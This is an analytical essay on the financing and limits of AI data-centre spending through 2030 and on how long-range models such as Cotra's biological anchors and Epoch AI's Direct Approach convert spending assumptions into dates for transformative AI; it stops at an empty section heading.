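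The companies found some of the money by cutting share buybacks from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion. They can make that cut only once, and Alphabet and Meta have already stopped buying back shares. Any spending beyond cash flow now has to come from savings, borrowing or new shares. The table shows how much they would need from these sources if capex grew by 60% a year and cash flow by 29%, starting from the annualized nine-month figures.

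| Year | Capex | Operating cash flow | Gap | Total gap since 2026, relative to that year's cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.74 trillion | $0.72 trillion | $0.02 trillion | 0.0 |
| 2027 | $1.19 trillion | $0.93 trillion | $0.25 trillion | 0.3 |
| 2028 | $1.90 trillion | $1.20 trillion | $0.70 trillion | 0.8 |
| 2029 | $3.04 trillion | $1.55 trillion | $1.49 trillion | 1.6 |
| 2030 | $4.87 trillion | $2.00 trillion | $2.86 trillion | 2.7 |

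The calculation leaves out interest, dividends and existing debt, but it suggests that finance need not stop the boom in 2027, because companies that generate nearly a trillion dollars can manage a gap of a quarter of a trillion. Bank of America expects a smaller gap of $163 billion, according to LaC News24. By 2029 the gap would be larger than the whole market these companies now borrow in. All American non-financial companies issued $940 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first ten months of 2026, according to Mint's *The AI boom now runs on debt* (2026). If the companies kept their borrowing at a fixed fraction of their cash flow, capex could grow only as fast as cash flow.

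Large technology companies are raising money in many ways. Finance.ua reports that Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and that Meta planned to sell $95 billion with support from the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Other investors own a growing share of the data centres. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside capital will pay for more than half of the $2.9 trillion of data-centre investment needed between 2025 and 2028. Private credit funds, which are specialised lenders, would provide about $800 billion of that outside capital. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, so they mostly rent computing capacity from cloud companies that lenders trust to repay.

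These arrangements enlarge the pool of money but make debt harder to see. The technology companies tend to pay for the chips, while outside lenders pay for buildings and power. A building may therefore carry debt worth 70% to 80% of its value even when its tenant has borrowed little. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees described the shift from cash flow to debt in *Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements. They thought the risks to financial stability were moderate, provided that AI companies met investors' high expectations for their earnings.

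Investors have since become more nervous. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, reported in Kommersant's *Долги растут не по уму*, 52% expected at least one of the largest technology companies to cut its capex within six months, up from 30% in October. Only 16% wanted companies to invest more. But the rating agency S&P expects the strain to be temporary. It forecasts negative free cash flow for six large companies in 2026 and 2027 and a recovery by 2029, according to 王 (2026) in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

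AI companies can still sell shares instead of borrowing. According to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in the largest initial public offering in history, after reporting a net loss of $104 billion for the previous nine months. Its shares opened 34% above the offering price, so some fund managers were still willing to buy, despite what fund managers had told Bank of America.

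### How much revenue would repay the investment?

AI revenue limits spending over a longer period than cash flow does, because lenders and shareholders eventually want their money back. CNA reports Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that the industry needs about $3.7 trillion of revenue a year by 2032. He puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at around $100 billion, which would have to grow by roughly 80% a year to reach $3.7 trillion by then.

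A single site shows where such a large requirement comes from. Scaling up Van Nieuwerburgh's costs for a 200-megawatt campus, a gigawatt needs about $28 billion of computing equipment, $11 billion of buildings and $2 billion of power infrastructure. Suppose the investors want a return of 10% a year, and the three parts last 5, 20 and 25 years. The yearly payment that repays a sum *C* over *n* years at a rate of return *r* is

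*C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)<sup>−n</sup>).*

For the one-gigawatt site, this gives

*computing equipment: $28 billion × 0.264 ≈ $7.4 billion*

*buildings: $11 billion × 0.117 ≈ $1.3 billion*

*power infrastructure: $2 billion × 0.110 ≈ $0.2 billion*

Electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour adds about $0.5 billion, so the site has to earn $9.4 billion a year, not counting staff and maintenance. It would hold about 421,000 Nvidia chips. If customers rented every chip for every hour of the year, the owner would break even at $2.56 per chip-hour. If they rented 70% of the hours, the break-even price would be $3.65. If the equipment lasted four years instead of five, the site would have to earn $10.9 billion a year.

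183 gigawatts would cost $1.7 trillion a year at $9.4 billion per gigawatt, a little under half of $3.7 trillion. That covers only the computation. The final customers also have to pay for the developers' research, staff and profits, so a total about twice as large is plausible.

The 80% growth rate counts only two developers, but cloud companies also sell AI to other customers. By 王's figures, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google took in about $110 billion in the third quarter, 56% more than a year earlier. At that pace they take in $440 billion a year, which would reach $3.7 trillion by 2032 if it grew 43% a year. But this starting point is too high, because it includes ordinary cloud services and some sales of Google's chips. The industry probably needs growth of between 43% and 80% a year.

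Anthropic's revenue has recently grown faster than either rate. It was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly 14 times that of a year before, according to The Week's *The AI bubble*. Growth like that cannot continue for six years. The article also puts the required revenue at $3.5 trillion, about 9% of US GDP, and calls it unlikely that AI companies will earn that much. The share would be smaller if they sold to the whole world, but customers would still have to move a large part of their budgets to AI, or AI would have to make the economy much bigger.

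### What Epoch AI found in 2024

Spending can only buy as much computation as can physically be built. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from 2024, was the first systematic treatment of these physical limits. It examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year, and estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow by 2030.

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, in FLOP |
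|---|---|
| Electric power, with a run spread over several US sites | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chip production | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Training data | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Delays within the computation itself | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, was likely to be feasible. Power was the constraint most likely to limit the size of training runs first, followed by chips.

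The researchers based their power estimate on Llama 3.1, a Meta model trained on 16,000 chips that drew 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP needs 5,000 times as much computation. They expected hardware in 2030 to be 4 times as energy-efficient, shorter number formats to double the efficiency again, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. They thought the US developer with the most power could obtain about 8 gigawatts.

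The researchers did not try to predict whether anyone would pay for the run. At the H800 rental price used earlier, it would cost over $400 billion. If FLOP per dollar improved by a factor of 1.4 each year for six years, it would cost about $60 billion, or about 120 times the estimated cost of Grok 4. To reach $60 billion, developers would need to multiply their spending on the largest run by 2.6 each year from 2025, slightly more than the 2.4 that Cottier and colleagues measured.

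### Electric power

Construction has at least kept up with Epoch AI's central projection, which started from a US data-centre capacity of about 40 gigawatts in 2024 and assumed growth of 15% a year. That would give 53 gigawatts in 2026. CNA puts current capacity at about 57 gigawatts, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same sites. Adding another 183 gigawatts by 2032 would require capacity to grow by roughly a quarter every year, near the top of the 10% to 30% that Epoch AI considered achievable.

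Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that a 200-megawatt site uses as much electricity as 170,000 average American households. At that rate, 183 gigawatts of such sites would use as much as 156 million households, which is more than the United States has.

Besides enough generating capacity, a new data centre needs permission to connect to the grid and transmission lines that can carry the power. Federal regulators approved a reform in June that aims to cut the wait for a connection from several years to about 90 days. But AEI's *AI infrastructure is a new asset class* points out that they cannot speed up permits for transmission lines or choose where new power stations go. Some towns have also become reluctant to host data centres.

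Power shortages could reduce spending, since a company has little reason to buy chips it cannot switch on. They could also increase it for a while, if companies build their own power stations. Power infrastructure is only about 5% of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's typical site, so an owner could pay several times the normal price for electricity supply and still finish the project. Delay is the more serious problem, because a chip that sits in a warehouse for a year loses a good part of its useful life.

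### Chips and memory

In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that about 100 million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 could be available for a single training run in 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. The main limits on chip supply were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit.

Production has grown quickly since then, though more slowly than in 2023. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. New suppliers have contributed to this growth. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped around 800,000 of the processors it makes for Google, about 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The combined computing power of these shipments doubled because the newer chips are also more powerful. Demand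 still exceeds supply, but a shortage limits compute more than it limits spending because it raises prices, as it did for memory in 2026.

Demand for chips may soon rise because developers will no longer benefit from lengthening their training runs. They have made their largest runs about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that these runs will reach the useful maximum of around nine months by 2027. After that, a developer whose compute had been growing fivefold a year would have growth of only about 3.6-fold, unless it bought chips faster than before.

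### The wait between ordering and using a data centre

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that investors prefer to expand in smaller steps, checking the results of each before paying for the next, because they do not know how much a thousandfold increase in compute would earn them. Each step takes longer than the last because bigger projects run into slower parts of the supply chain.

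| What the developer has to do | Size of the investment | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Pay for a major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Pay for a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

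Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, which would have reached $1 trillion around 2030 if it grew 2.2 times a year. The longer waits move that date to about 2035. Adding one year per tenfold increase would move it only to 2032, so most of the postponement comes from delays that accumulate over successive rounds of investment. The later date still implies average growth of about 50% a year.

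The size of the effect is uncertain. Near its end, the same essay gives eight months instead of a year for each tenfold increase, and says four months might be right. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site will take four or five years. Permits and construction can overlap, and a government that wanted to move faster could shorten the process further.

Developers' spending has not slowed. OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The argument's weakest assumption now seems to be that investors wait for results before investing more. Alphabet has signed purchase commitments worth several times its yearly capex, so it has agreed to pay for later steps before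 it knows the results of earlier ones.

Late delivery is nevertheless beginning to reduce reported spending. Microsoft had planned about $50 billion of capex for the third quarter and spent $45.2 billion. Fitzgerald reports that the company also lowered its 2026 guidance by $5 billion because outside suppliers had delivered data-centre capacity late. The reduction is small and did not come from any loss of interest in AI.

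By 2026 the emphasis in the literature had moved from physical limits towards returns. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also considered continued exponential growth in compute technically feasible until around 2030, but warned that companies might cut their investment sharply if it failed to produce revenue. The report presents four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, and two of them involve weaker investment. In one, progress stalls, and a large drop in investment is one possible reason. In the other, investors see lower returns and progress slows.

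### Is this a bubble?

People who call the AI boom a bubble usually expect AI to resemble railways and the internet, which were as useful as their promoters claimed even though investors in both lost fortunes. They think companies are building too much out of fear of missing out, and that the revenue will arrive too late to repay the debt. When American telecoms companies collapsed in the early 2000s, customers were using less than 3% of the fibre-optic cable the companies had laid. AI-linked companies have gained around $27 trillion in stock-market value since the launch of ChatGPT, according to The Week, so a loss of confidence would affect many people who never chose to buy AI shares.

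The comparison with telecoms is least convincing on unused capacity, because data-centre owners currently have no equivalent of dark fibre. The rental price of AI chips has risen this year, which would be very strange in a glut. By 王's account, Microsoft's customers have signed contracts for $677 billion of future services, 73% more than a year ago. The share of American companies using AI also rose from 13% to 25% in the year to October.

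Strong demand today does not guarantee that the investment will pay off, because customers may not be able to keep paying for the chips they rent. Cloud companies' order books depend on a small number of AI developers, which pay partly with money raised from investors. If investors stopped funding these developers, some of the contracts would be worth less than they appear, and the cloud companies would be left with buildings and debt. Chip suppliers that help customers raise money could then lose both their sales and whatever they had lent or guaranteed.

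AI hardware also has a short useful life. Most of the money in an AI site goes into chips that may last four to six years. The railways and fibre that survived the earlier crashes stayed useful for decades, and later owners bought them cheaply. An investor who is right about AI but three years too early could lose most of the money spent on the chips.

CNA quotes Van Nieuwerburgh comparing the opacity of the financing to that of the American mortgage market before 2008, but he doesn't consider a crisis imminent, and strong demand could still support the projects. The evidence fits his position fairly well. There is little sign so far that companies have built more than customers want to use, but it is very uncertain whether customers will pay enough.

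Politics could affect whether spending keeps growing. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, an investment manager quoted by Kommersant said the result had added uncertainty about regulation to the existing financial risks. Some AI executives have suggested that slower development might be safer. A pause that delayed new products would also delay revenue but not interest payments, so it would be hardest on the companies with the most debt.

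### Slower growth is different from a fall

A forecaster who expects "the end of the boom" may mean that spending will fall or only that it will grow less quickly. Either would slow the growth of compute, but by different amounts. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute has been growing 2.5 times a year, so that 60% of it was installed in the latest year, and that chips become 30% more cost-effective each year. If no chips are retired, the next year looks like this:

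| Change in spending | New compute, compared with the previous year's | Growth of the total stock |
|---|---|---|
| Up 60% | 2.08 times | 2.25 times |
| Up 29%, in line with cash flow | 1.68 times | 2.0 times |
| No change | 1.30 times | 1.8 times |
| Down 25% | 0.98 times | 1.6 times |
| Down 50% | 0.65 times | 1.4 times |

Even if spending halved, the stock of AI computing power would grow by about 40% in the first year. If spending instead stayed flat, the stock's annual growth would fall from a factor of 2.5 to 1.8 in the first year, 1.6 in the second and 1.5 in the third, and would eventually approach the 1.3 that comes from better hardware alone. Growth would slow further once the chips bought during the boom began to wear out.

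If AI spending fell, data-centre owners with empty machines and debts to pay would cut their prices, as telecoms companies did with their unused fibre. They might not do so if spending only levelled off. Lower prices would let developers that still had money buy more computation per dollar, so the largest training run could keep growing for a time while the industry shrank.

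## How do long-range models turn spending into a date for transformative AI?

Growth in AI spending has to slow at some point, and anyone who models AI over many decades has to decide when. The best-known attempt, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy (2020), estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It is one of the few sources that give a figure for AI spending in every year up to 2100. Cotra published it as a draft and asked readers not to share it widely, but Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) calls it the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s.

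### The biological anchors model

The model starts with the amount of compute that a developer would need to train transformative AI using the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knows this amount, so Cotra uses a probability distribution. She bases it on the human brain, which shows that a certain amount of computation can produce general intelligence. As Epoch AI points out, there is no single obvious way to measure the compute that went into "training" the brain, so she combines six hypotheses. The lowest estimate is the computation in one human lifetime, about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP before adjustments. The highest is the computation of all animal brains over the course of evolution, about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. She gives most weight to the hypotheses based on neural networks that run on roughly as much computation as the brain. Their median requirement is between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>38</sup>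 FLOP, depending mainly on how long a model has to act before it gets feedback, which could be a second or several years.

Cotra assumes that better algorithms then halve the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the hypothesis, until algorithmic progress reaches a limit.

The other half of the model is the compute that a developer can afford in year *t*:

*affordable compute(t) = S(t) × FLOP per dollar(t).*

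*S(t)* is willingness to spend, the most that any developer would pay for a single training run in that year. In the 2020 version, a dollar buys 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP in 2025, and this doubles every 2.5 years up to a maximum of 10<sup>24</sup>. The probability for each year is then

*P(t) = probability that (requirement with 2020 algorithms ÷ algorithmic gain(t)) ≤ affordable compute(t).*

The model uses a single estimate of affordable compute for each year, so the spread of possible dates comes from uncertainty about how much compute transformative AI requires. It does not account for the chance that spending will differ from the forecast, though Cotra also published an aggressive and a conservative set of inputs.

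*P(t)* is the probability that someone could afford the necessary compute, which is not quite the probability that transformative AI exists. New regulation or a shortage of suitable training data could delay transformative AI, and researchers could find a cheaper way to build it than training one large model. Cotra judged that these considerations roughly cancelled out. Her model gave a 46% chance of affordable compute by 2050, and she gave 2050 as her median date for transformative AI.

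### Spending from 2025 to 2100

The spending path grows exponentially until it reaches a fixed share of national output:

*S(t) = min(S<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>(t − 2025)/d</sup>, share × GDP(t)).*

Here *S<sub>0</sub>* is the cost of the most expensive run in 2025, *d* is the doubling time in years, and GDP is the output of the world's largest national economy. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives a starting cost of $1 billion and a doubling time of 2.5 years. The cap is 1% of GDP, and GDP grows by 3% a year. All amounts are in 2020 dollars. With US output of about $21 trillion in 2020, these inputs give the following path. The last column shows the probabilities Hadshar reports for Cotra's best-guess inputs.

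| Year | Cap (1% of US output) | Largest run | FLOP per dollar | Affordable compute (FLOP) | Probability that it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $243 billion | $1 billion | 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | – |
| 2030 | $282 billion | $4 billion | 1.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | about 8% |
| 2050 | $510 billion | $510 billion | 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> | about 46% |
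| 2100 | $2.2 trillion | $2.2 trillion | 10<sup>24</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>36</sup> | about 78% |

The cap takes effect when the exponential curve meets 1% of GDP. With both sides in billions of dollars, that is when

*2<sup>(t − 2025)/2.5</sup> = 243 × 1.03<sup>t − 2025</sup>.*

Taking logarithms gives

*t − 2025 = ln 243 ÷ (ln 2 ÷ 2.5 − ln 1.03) ≈ 22,*

so the cap binds in 2047, when the largest run costs about $470 billion. The formula has a sharp corner at that point. Cotra has the doubling time lengthen as spending nears the cap, so her own curve is smoother and somewhat lower around 2047.

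For example, if the compute requirement halves every three years from 2020, algorithms in 2050 are about 1,000 times as efficient as in 2020. The 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP affordable in 2050 is then equivalent to 2 × 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is roughly in the middle of the range from 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>38</sup> that Cotra considers most likely, so the probability for 2050 is close to a half.

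The cost of the largest training run grows by 32% a year until 2047 and by 3% a year afterwards. Between 2050 and 2100, that cost rises a little more than fourfold, while FLOP per dollar rises about 2,400-fold. The forecast for the second half of the century therefore depends mostly on assumptions about American economic growth and computer hardware, and very little on assumptions about investors.

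The cap makes little difference by 2050. Without it, the largest run that year would cost $1 trillion instead of $510 billion. But by 2100, exponential growth would raise the cost to a billion billion dollars, nearly 5,000 times US output.

### Cotra's reasons for her numbers

According to a 2018 OpenAI analysis, the cost of the largest training runs was doubling every few months. A billion-dollar run by 2025 was consistent with that trend, and Google and a few other companies could afford one. Cotra thought several companies were excited enough about deep learning to spend a few hundred million dollars on experiments that earned little revenue. She also expected the most expensive run at any time to be one that outsiders had not heard of. In 2020 she guessed that unpublished runs already cost $2–8 million, several times the cost of AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game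 StarCraft II. She thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. Spending on the largest run would then have to grow about 1.9-fold a year to reach $1 billion by the end of 2025.

She derived the growth rate from what a company might pay in 2040 if it believed it could build a transformative model. The leading technology companies had $50–100 billion in cash and market values around ten times as large, and could probably borrow up to half of their market value. If AI kept improving, they would also become a larger part of the economy. From this, she estimated that a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project by 2040. The whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for its final training run, which left around $100 billion for that run.

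To grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years, spending must double every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to two years for the period to 2040. Hadshar's list gives 2.5 years, which allows for slower growth as spending approaches the cap. If spending kept doubling every two years, it would reach the cap in 2042 instead of 2047.

The cap comes from government megaprojects. Cotra took the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as evidence that a country could spend about 0.75% of its output for four years. Since transformative AI would probably be worth more than either, she raised this to 1% for five years. She then assumed that the final run would account for a fifth of the project's cost:

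*1% of GDP × 5 years ÷ 5 = 1% of one year's GDP.*

A training run at the cap is therefore part of a project that costs 5% of a year's output, or about 1% a year for five years. The Manhattan and Apollo programmes each took about 0.4% of US output in their most expensive years, which is less than half that share.

### How the 2025 forecast turned out

Grok 4, the most expensive known training run of 2025, cost an estimated $490 million. US prices rose by roughly a quarter between 2020 and 2025, so Cotra's best guess of $1 billion is about $1.25 billion in 2025 dollars, or 2.5 times the cost of Grok 4. Her conservative forecast of $300 million is about $375 million in 2025 dollars, so the outcome fell between her two figures. A developer may have completed a larger run in secret, as she expected, which would make her best guess more accurate.

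Cotra's forecast of total budgets, by contrast, was too low. She thought a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars would be possible by 2040, but Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026. In 2020 even a $10 billion AI project seemed extravagant, since it would have taken about 40% of Google's yearly research and development budget. OpenAI paid about $16 billion for compute in 2025. Spending on AI rose much sooner than Cotra expected, but developers put a smaller share of it into their largest training runs.

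Cotra's growth rate may turn out to be the larger error. Her spending path grows by 32% a year from 2025, whereas the record cost of a training run has roughly doubled each year since GPT-4. If that cost kept doubling from Grok 4's $490 million, it would overtake her path in 2027 or 2028 and reach about $16 billion by 2030, three times her figure for that year in current dollars. She expected spending to rise rapidly to $1 billion and then much more slowly. So far, the rapid phase has started from a lower level and lasted longer than she expected.

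In August 2022 she revised the model and moved her median date from 2050 to 2040. In the original report she had called 2040 the most aggressive median that she considered plausible. The revision raised FLOP per dollar in 2025 from 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 3.8 × 10<sup>18</sup>, for three reasons. She had based the 2020 figure on an older Nvidia chip, and its replacement was 2 to 3 times as powerful. Large companies paid 2 to 3 times less for chips than the rental price she had used. Training runs were also achieving about 50% utilisation, when she had assumed a third. With the middle of each range, the combined correction is

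*2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4,*

which matches the ratio of the new figure to the old one.

Technology shares had fallen sharply, and she thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was a little less likely than before, so her view of spending did not bring her date forward. The change in FLOP per dollar explains only part of the shift. Until 2047, spending and hardware each add 0.12 orders of magnitude a year to affordable compute, and halving the compute requirement every three years is equivalent to another 0.10. At that combined rate of 0.34, a tenfold gain in FLOP per dollar brings every date forward by about three years. The other seven years must have come from other changes in her thinking.

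The original hardware figure now looks better than the revised one. Grok 4 used 246 million chip-hours. If its chips had the same peak speed as the Nvidia H800 and utilisation was 25% to 35%, the run took 2 to 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> per dollar. The total is within a factor of two of the 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that the 2020 inputs give for 2025. With the revised hardware figure and the same spending, the model would give 3.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which is more than ten times too high. Hadshar judged the revision more favourably in 2023, because Epoch AI had estimated even more operations per dollar than Cotra's new figure. That estimate probably assumed chips running at full speed, which they don't reach in training runs.

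### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

In May 2023, Epoch AI released an interactive model called the Direct Approach. Like Cotra's model, it has a compute requirement that falls over time and an affordable amount of compute that rises, but it does not use the brain to estimate the requirement.

It uses scaling laws instead. These are formulas, fitted to earlier training runs, that predict how closely a language model will imitate human text if a developer trains it with a given amount of compute. The remaining gap between the model and real human writing can be expressed as an average error *ε* per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Suppose an ideal judge reads a text that a human wrote and tries to decide whether it came from a human or the model. Each token gives the judge *ε* units of evidence on average, so reaching odds of ten to one takes about

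*ln 10 ÷ ε ≈ 2.3 ÷ ε tokens.*

If the model's error is 0.001 per token, the judge needs to read about 2,300 tokens, or a few pages, to tell whether a human or the model wrote them. More training compute reduces the error, so the judge needs more text. If the judge still couldn't tell after reading something as long as a scientific paper, the model should be able to do the intellectual work of writing one. The compute needed to reach that point is an upper limit on the compute needed to automate the work, because other methods may take less compute than perfect imitation.

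Epoch AI started from spending of $60 million on the largest training run in 2023, which is between the two estimates of GPT-4's cost. It then assumed that spending would grow by 34% to 91.4% a year (80% confidence interval), with a midpoint of about 60% on a logarithmic scale. Unlike Cotra, Epoch AI treated spending growth as uncertain, so its model draws a new growth rate for each simulated future. The results vary slightly each time the model runs, and Hadshar reports averages of five runs.

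The table compares the two models. The Direct Approach's spending figures follow from its published starting value and growth rates. Its figures in brackets use the two ends of the interval. Algorithmic progress is measured in orders of magnitude per year.

| | Biological anchors | Direct Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the requirement | Human brain and evolution | Scaling laws for language models |
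| Growth in spending | 32% a year until the cap | 34% to 91% a year |
| Algorithmic progress | 0.09 to 0.15 | 0.21 to 0.65 |
| Largest run in 2025 | $1 billion | $0.15 billion ($0.11–0.22 billion) |
| Largest run in 2030 | $4 billion | $1.6 billion ($0.5–5.6 billion) |
| Largest run in 2036 | $21 billion | $27 billion |
| Probability by 2050 | 46% | 70% |
| Probability by 2100 | 78% | 80% |
| Median date | 2050, later revised to 2040 | 2036 |

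The Direct Approach has an earlier median than Cotra's model because it assumes a lower compute requirement and faster algorithmic progress. Spending does not explain the difference, since Cotra's model has higher spending before 2035 and the largest run costs about the same in both models in 2036, when the Direct Approach reaches a probability of one half. Epoch AI had newer evidence on algorithmic progress. By late 2022, its researchers estimated that the compute needed for a given result was halving every nine months, whereas Cotra had assumed a halving time of 2 to 3.5 years and said that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

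The models give almost the same probability of transformative AI by 2100 and disagree mostly about the years before 2050. Between 2050 and 2100, the cumulative probability rises by ten percentage points in the Direct Approach, compared with 32 in Cotra's model.

The Direct Approach has been less accurate on spending so far. Even the top of its range for 2025, $220 million, is less than half the estimated cost of Grok 4. This error should have little effect on the date. If the model started from $490 million in 2025 and spending then grew by 60% a year, the largest run of 2030 would cost about three times as much as in the table. That would move the date forward by less than a year if algorithms improved as fast as Epoch AI assumed.

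Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that the cost of training a machine-learning system grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year between 2009 and mid-2022, a factor of about 3.1. That is well above the Direct Approach's range of 34% to 91% a year for spending growth. The study also estimated when the largest training run would cost more than $233 billion, about 1% of US output in 2021, because that level was so important in Cotra's work. Starting from the cost of Grok 4, costs would reach that level in early 2031 if they grew by a factor of 3.1 a year, or in about 2039 if they grew by 60% a year.

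Epoch AI described the default inputs as extrapolations of past trends, not as the considered views of its staff.

### Can anyone forecast spending for 75 years?

One objection to Cotra's report is that nobody can know what companies will pay for computation in 2080. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* adds that, by her own account, Cotra spent most of her time on the compute requirement and relatively little on spending, hardware prices and algorithms. She considered the hardware forecasts the numbers in the report most likely to be "knowably mistaken", and she thought they became much less reliable after about 2040.

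This objection applies less to the spending forecast than it seems to. The forecast extrapolates exponential growth for 22 years, not 75, and then assumes only that the largest run stays at a constant share of output. That share could easily be wrong, but the error would have a limited effect. Between 2030 and 2050, affordable compute and better algorithms together gain about 6.5 orders of magnitude in Cotra's model, and the probability of transformative AI rises by 38 percentage points, so each factor of ten adds about 6 points. If spending were capped at 0.1% of GDP instead of 1%, the largest run would reach the cap in late 2037 and cost $51 billion in 2050, and the probability for 2050 would fall from 46% to about 40%.

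Spending matters so little here because the distribution over the compute requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. A reader who thinks the requirement is six or seven orders of magnitude lower than Cotra does would get the same probability for 2030 that she gets for 2050, with the same spending path. For someone with a much narrower distribution, the same difference in spending could move the probability from nearly zero to nearly one.

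Holden Karnofsky, who was one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, makes a more modest case for the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the model useful because it limits which dates are reasonable, even if it can't identify the right one. This is a fair defence of the report as a whole, but Cotra's best guess for spending isn't enough to set those limits. The early limit depends on the highest plausible spending and the late limit on the lowest. The record of the past few years suggests that these two spending figures should be far apart.

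Some trends cannot continue for long, which supports using some kind of cap. *AI and Compute*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, extended the rapid growth in training compute that OpenAI had described in 2018. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost of staying on that trend would become unsustainable before the end of the 2020s. Cotra's assumption of slower growth after 2025 was a reasonable response to the same problem.

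Tying the ceiling to one country's output is more doubtful, because the largest developers sell and raise money worldwide. World output is about four times that of the United States, and spending would reach a cap of 1% of world output around 2053. The cap also limits dollars, so the number of operations it allows depends on chip prices. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, a government that persuaded or forced its suppliers to sell at cost could buy up to four times as many chips for the same money.

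### Why count only the largest run?

The models use the cost of one training run because they express the requirement for transformative AI as the compute for one run. But Denain and Wu found that final training runs make up a minority of developers' research compute spending, so two companies with the same total budget can have very different values of *S(t)*.

Cotra thought that in 2020 a whole project cost 10 to 100 times as much as its final training run. She expected the ratio to fall to between 2 and 10 as runs became more expensive and companies had more reason to save on everything else. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost about ten times as much as its final runs, excluding salaries. If that ratio persisted until 2047, a run at the cap of 1% of US output would need research compute worth 10% of a year's output. With Cotra's ratio of five, the whole project would cost 5%. Either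 developers will have to devote a much larger share of their compute to the final run than they do today, or the largest run will stop growing well below the cap.

A more basic problem is that *S(t)* leaves out spending on inference. If a developer improves a model by letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it, transformative AI might need less training compute than the distribution implies and more spending on inference. One can correct for this by lowering the training compute requirement, but the spending forecast provides no basis for deciding how much to lower it.

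### Spending that doesn't depend on results

In both models, willingness to spend depends on the calendar year and not on what AI can do or how much it earns. If the compute requirement is fairly low, AI would become very useful in the 2020s or early 2030s, revenue would grow quickly, and developers would have good reason to spend more than Cotra's path allows. If the requirement is very high, customers may be disappointed for decades, and investors may give up long before a training run costs $470 billion. Linking spending to results would probably make both an early date and no transformative AI this century more likely.

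Cotra's argument for her growth rate depends on her estimate of what a company would pay in 2040 if it could see the prospect of building a transformative model. That estimate fits a world where AI is going well, but as a forecast across all scenarios it is closer to an upper limit than to a median. AI has gone well in the past few years, and total budgets have exceeded her expectations.

Modellers have mainly dealt with the fixed spending path by building more complicated models. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* extends Cotra's framework so that spending accelerates as AI approaches human-level ability, and the extra money speeds up progress in hardware and algorithms. This requires new assumptions about how strongly investors respond to progress, and there is much less historical data on that than on the cost of training runs.

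## What changes when forecasters' spending figures replace the modellers' own?

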